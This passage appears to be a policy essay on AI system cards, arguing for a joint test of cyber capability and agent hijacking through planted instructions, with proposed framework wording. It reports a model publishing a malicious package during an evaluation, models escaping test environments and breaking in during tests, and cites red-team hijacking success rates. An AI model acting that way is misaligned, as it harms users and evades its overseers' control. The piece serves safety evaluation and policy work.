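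Some other sections of the new card come closer to a joint test. One measures the model's tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, and another covers escapes from test environments. Anthropic may have added the first because Mythos 5 had published a malicious package during one of the company's own evaluations. Both sections concern a model misusing its skills on its own initiative, and both are in the alignment chapter, so Anthropic now covers three routes to harm in three different chapters.

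Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, is also unimpressed by how Anthropic combines its evidence. He calls its judgements about the categories in its main policy "a function of vibes", though he thinks they usually lead to good decisions. A joint test would replace one of the largest guesses with a measurement, though some judgement would still be needed.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra has a similar gap. OpenAI ran the jailbreak and hijacking tests with different safeguards, so a reader can't combine the results into an estimate for the product customers use. The gap matters more for a model rated Critical than for a weaker one.

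### One chapter or two

It makes sense to keep the chapters separate because different people are usually responsible for the two problems. The team that assesses catastrophic risk has to decide whether a model is safe to release, while product engineers and customers can reduce hijacking by changing filters and permissions. Anthropic can improve its probes in a week without reopening its assessment of the model's hacking skill.

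Separate tests also produce clearer thresholds. Fable 5.1's hijacking rate in coding rose from 9% to 57% because Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, while the model stayed the same. A threshold based on that rate could put a model in a different tier whenever someone built a better attacker. And if a low hijacking rate could offset a high capability score, a developer would have an incentive to test with a weak attacker.

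Separate scores are also easier to compare. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. Against most other models, they succeeded between 24% and 53% of the time. A joint test that copied each company's own product could not produce this ranking. Even these scores aren't fully comparable, because the Claude models ran with their cyber classifiers on and the other models may or may not have had safeguards.

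The argument for a joint chapter is that the safeguards affect both results. Anthropic's fallback reduces the skill available to an attacker but apparently makes some hijackings easier. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what a hijacked Opus 4.8 can do with a customer's permissions. Neither chapter measures this, and vetted users need the information even more than other users do.

Developers can't rely on detecting such problems early after release, since Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest break-ins by its own models during tests. The forum post on OpenAI's framework argues that cyber misuse is relatively low-stakes for models behind a company's own interface, because small-scale misuse will probably come to light before large-scale misuse and the company can then withdraw the model. This is reasonable for jailbreaks, where suspicious requests come from the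 attacker's account. But a hijacked agent acts through the account of an honest customer, who may not notice anything either.

The best arrangement is to keep both chapters and add a short joint test between them. The capability score should continue to determine the tier, and the joint result should determine what safeguards an agent needs before release. A good joint result should never lower the tier, for the same reason that a low hijacking rate shouldn't.

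### Wording that would close the gap

A company could add this to its framework:

> If a model has crossed a cyber threshold and we offer it as an agent that reads third-party content, we will measure how much of an offensive task it completes when a third party plants the goal. We will test it with the safeguards and typical permissions of each customer group, including vetted users, and consider the result before release.

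This rule applies only to skilled models that act as agents, so it wouldn't burden a developer releasing a simple chatbot. The phrase "each group of customers" would prevent a company from testing only its most heavily guarded version. Anthropic would have to start the rule at Tier 1, because a Tier 2 rule would not yet apply to Mythos 5.1.

System cards should also state which model answered in each test and which safeguards were on. Anthropic already gives most of this information for Fable 5.1, and without it readers could not have known that the hijacked model was usually Opus 4.8.

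The EU Code would need only small changes, because its list of risk sources already includes the relevant capabilities and conditions. It could list planted instructions, alongside jailbreaks and further training, as an example of the pressure that safeguards must withstand. It could also call for developers to test risk sources together when one makes another worse.

California may not need to change its law. Large developers there already face penalties if they fail to follow their own published frameworks, so a company that adopted the wording would be legally bound by it. At Anthropic, the wording belongs in the Frontier Compliance Framework, which already contains the cyber tiers and is the company's framework under the California law.
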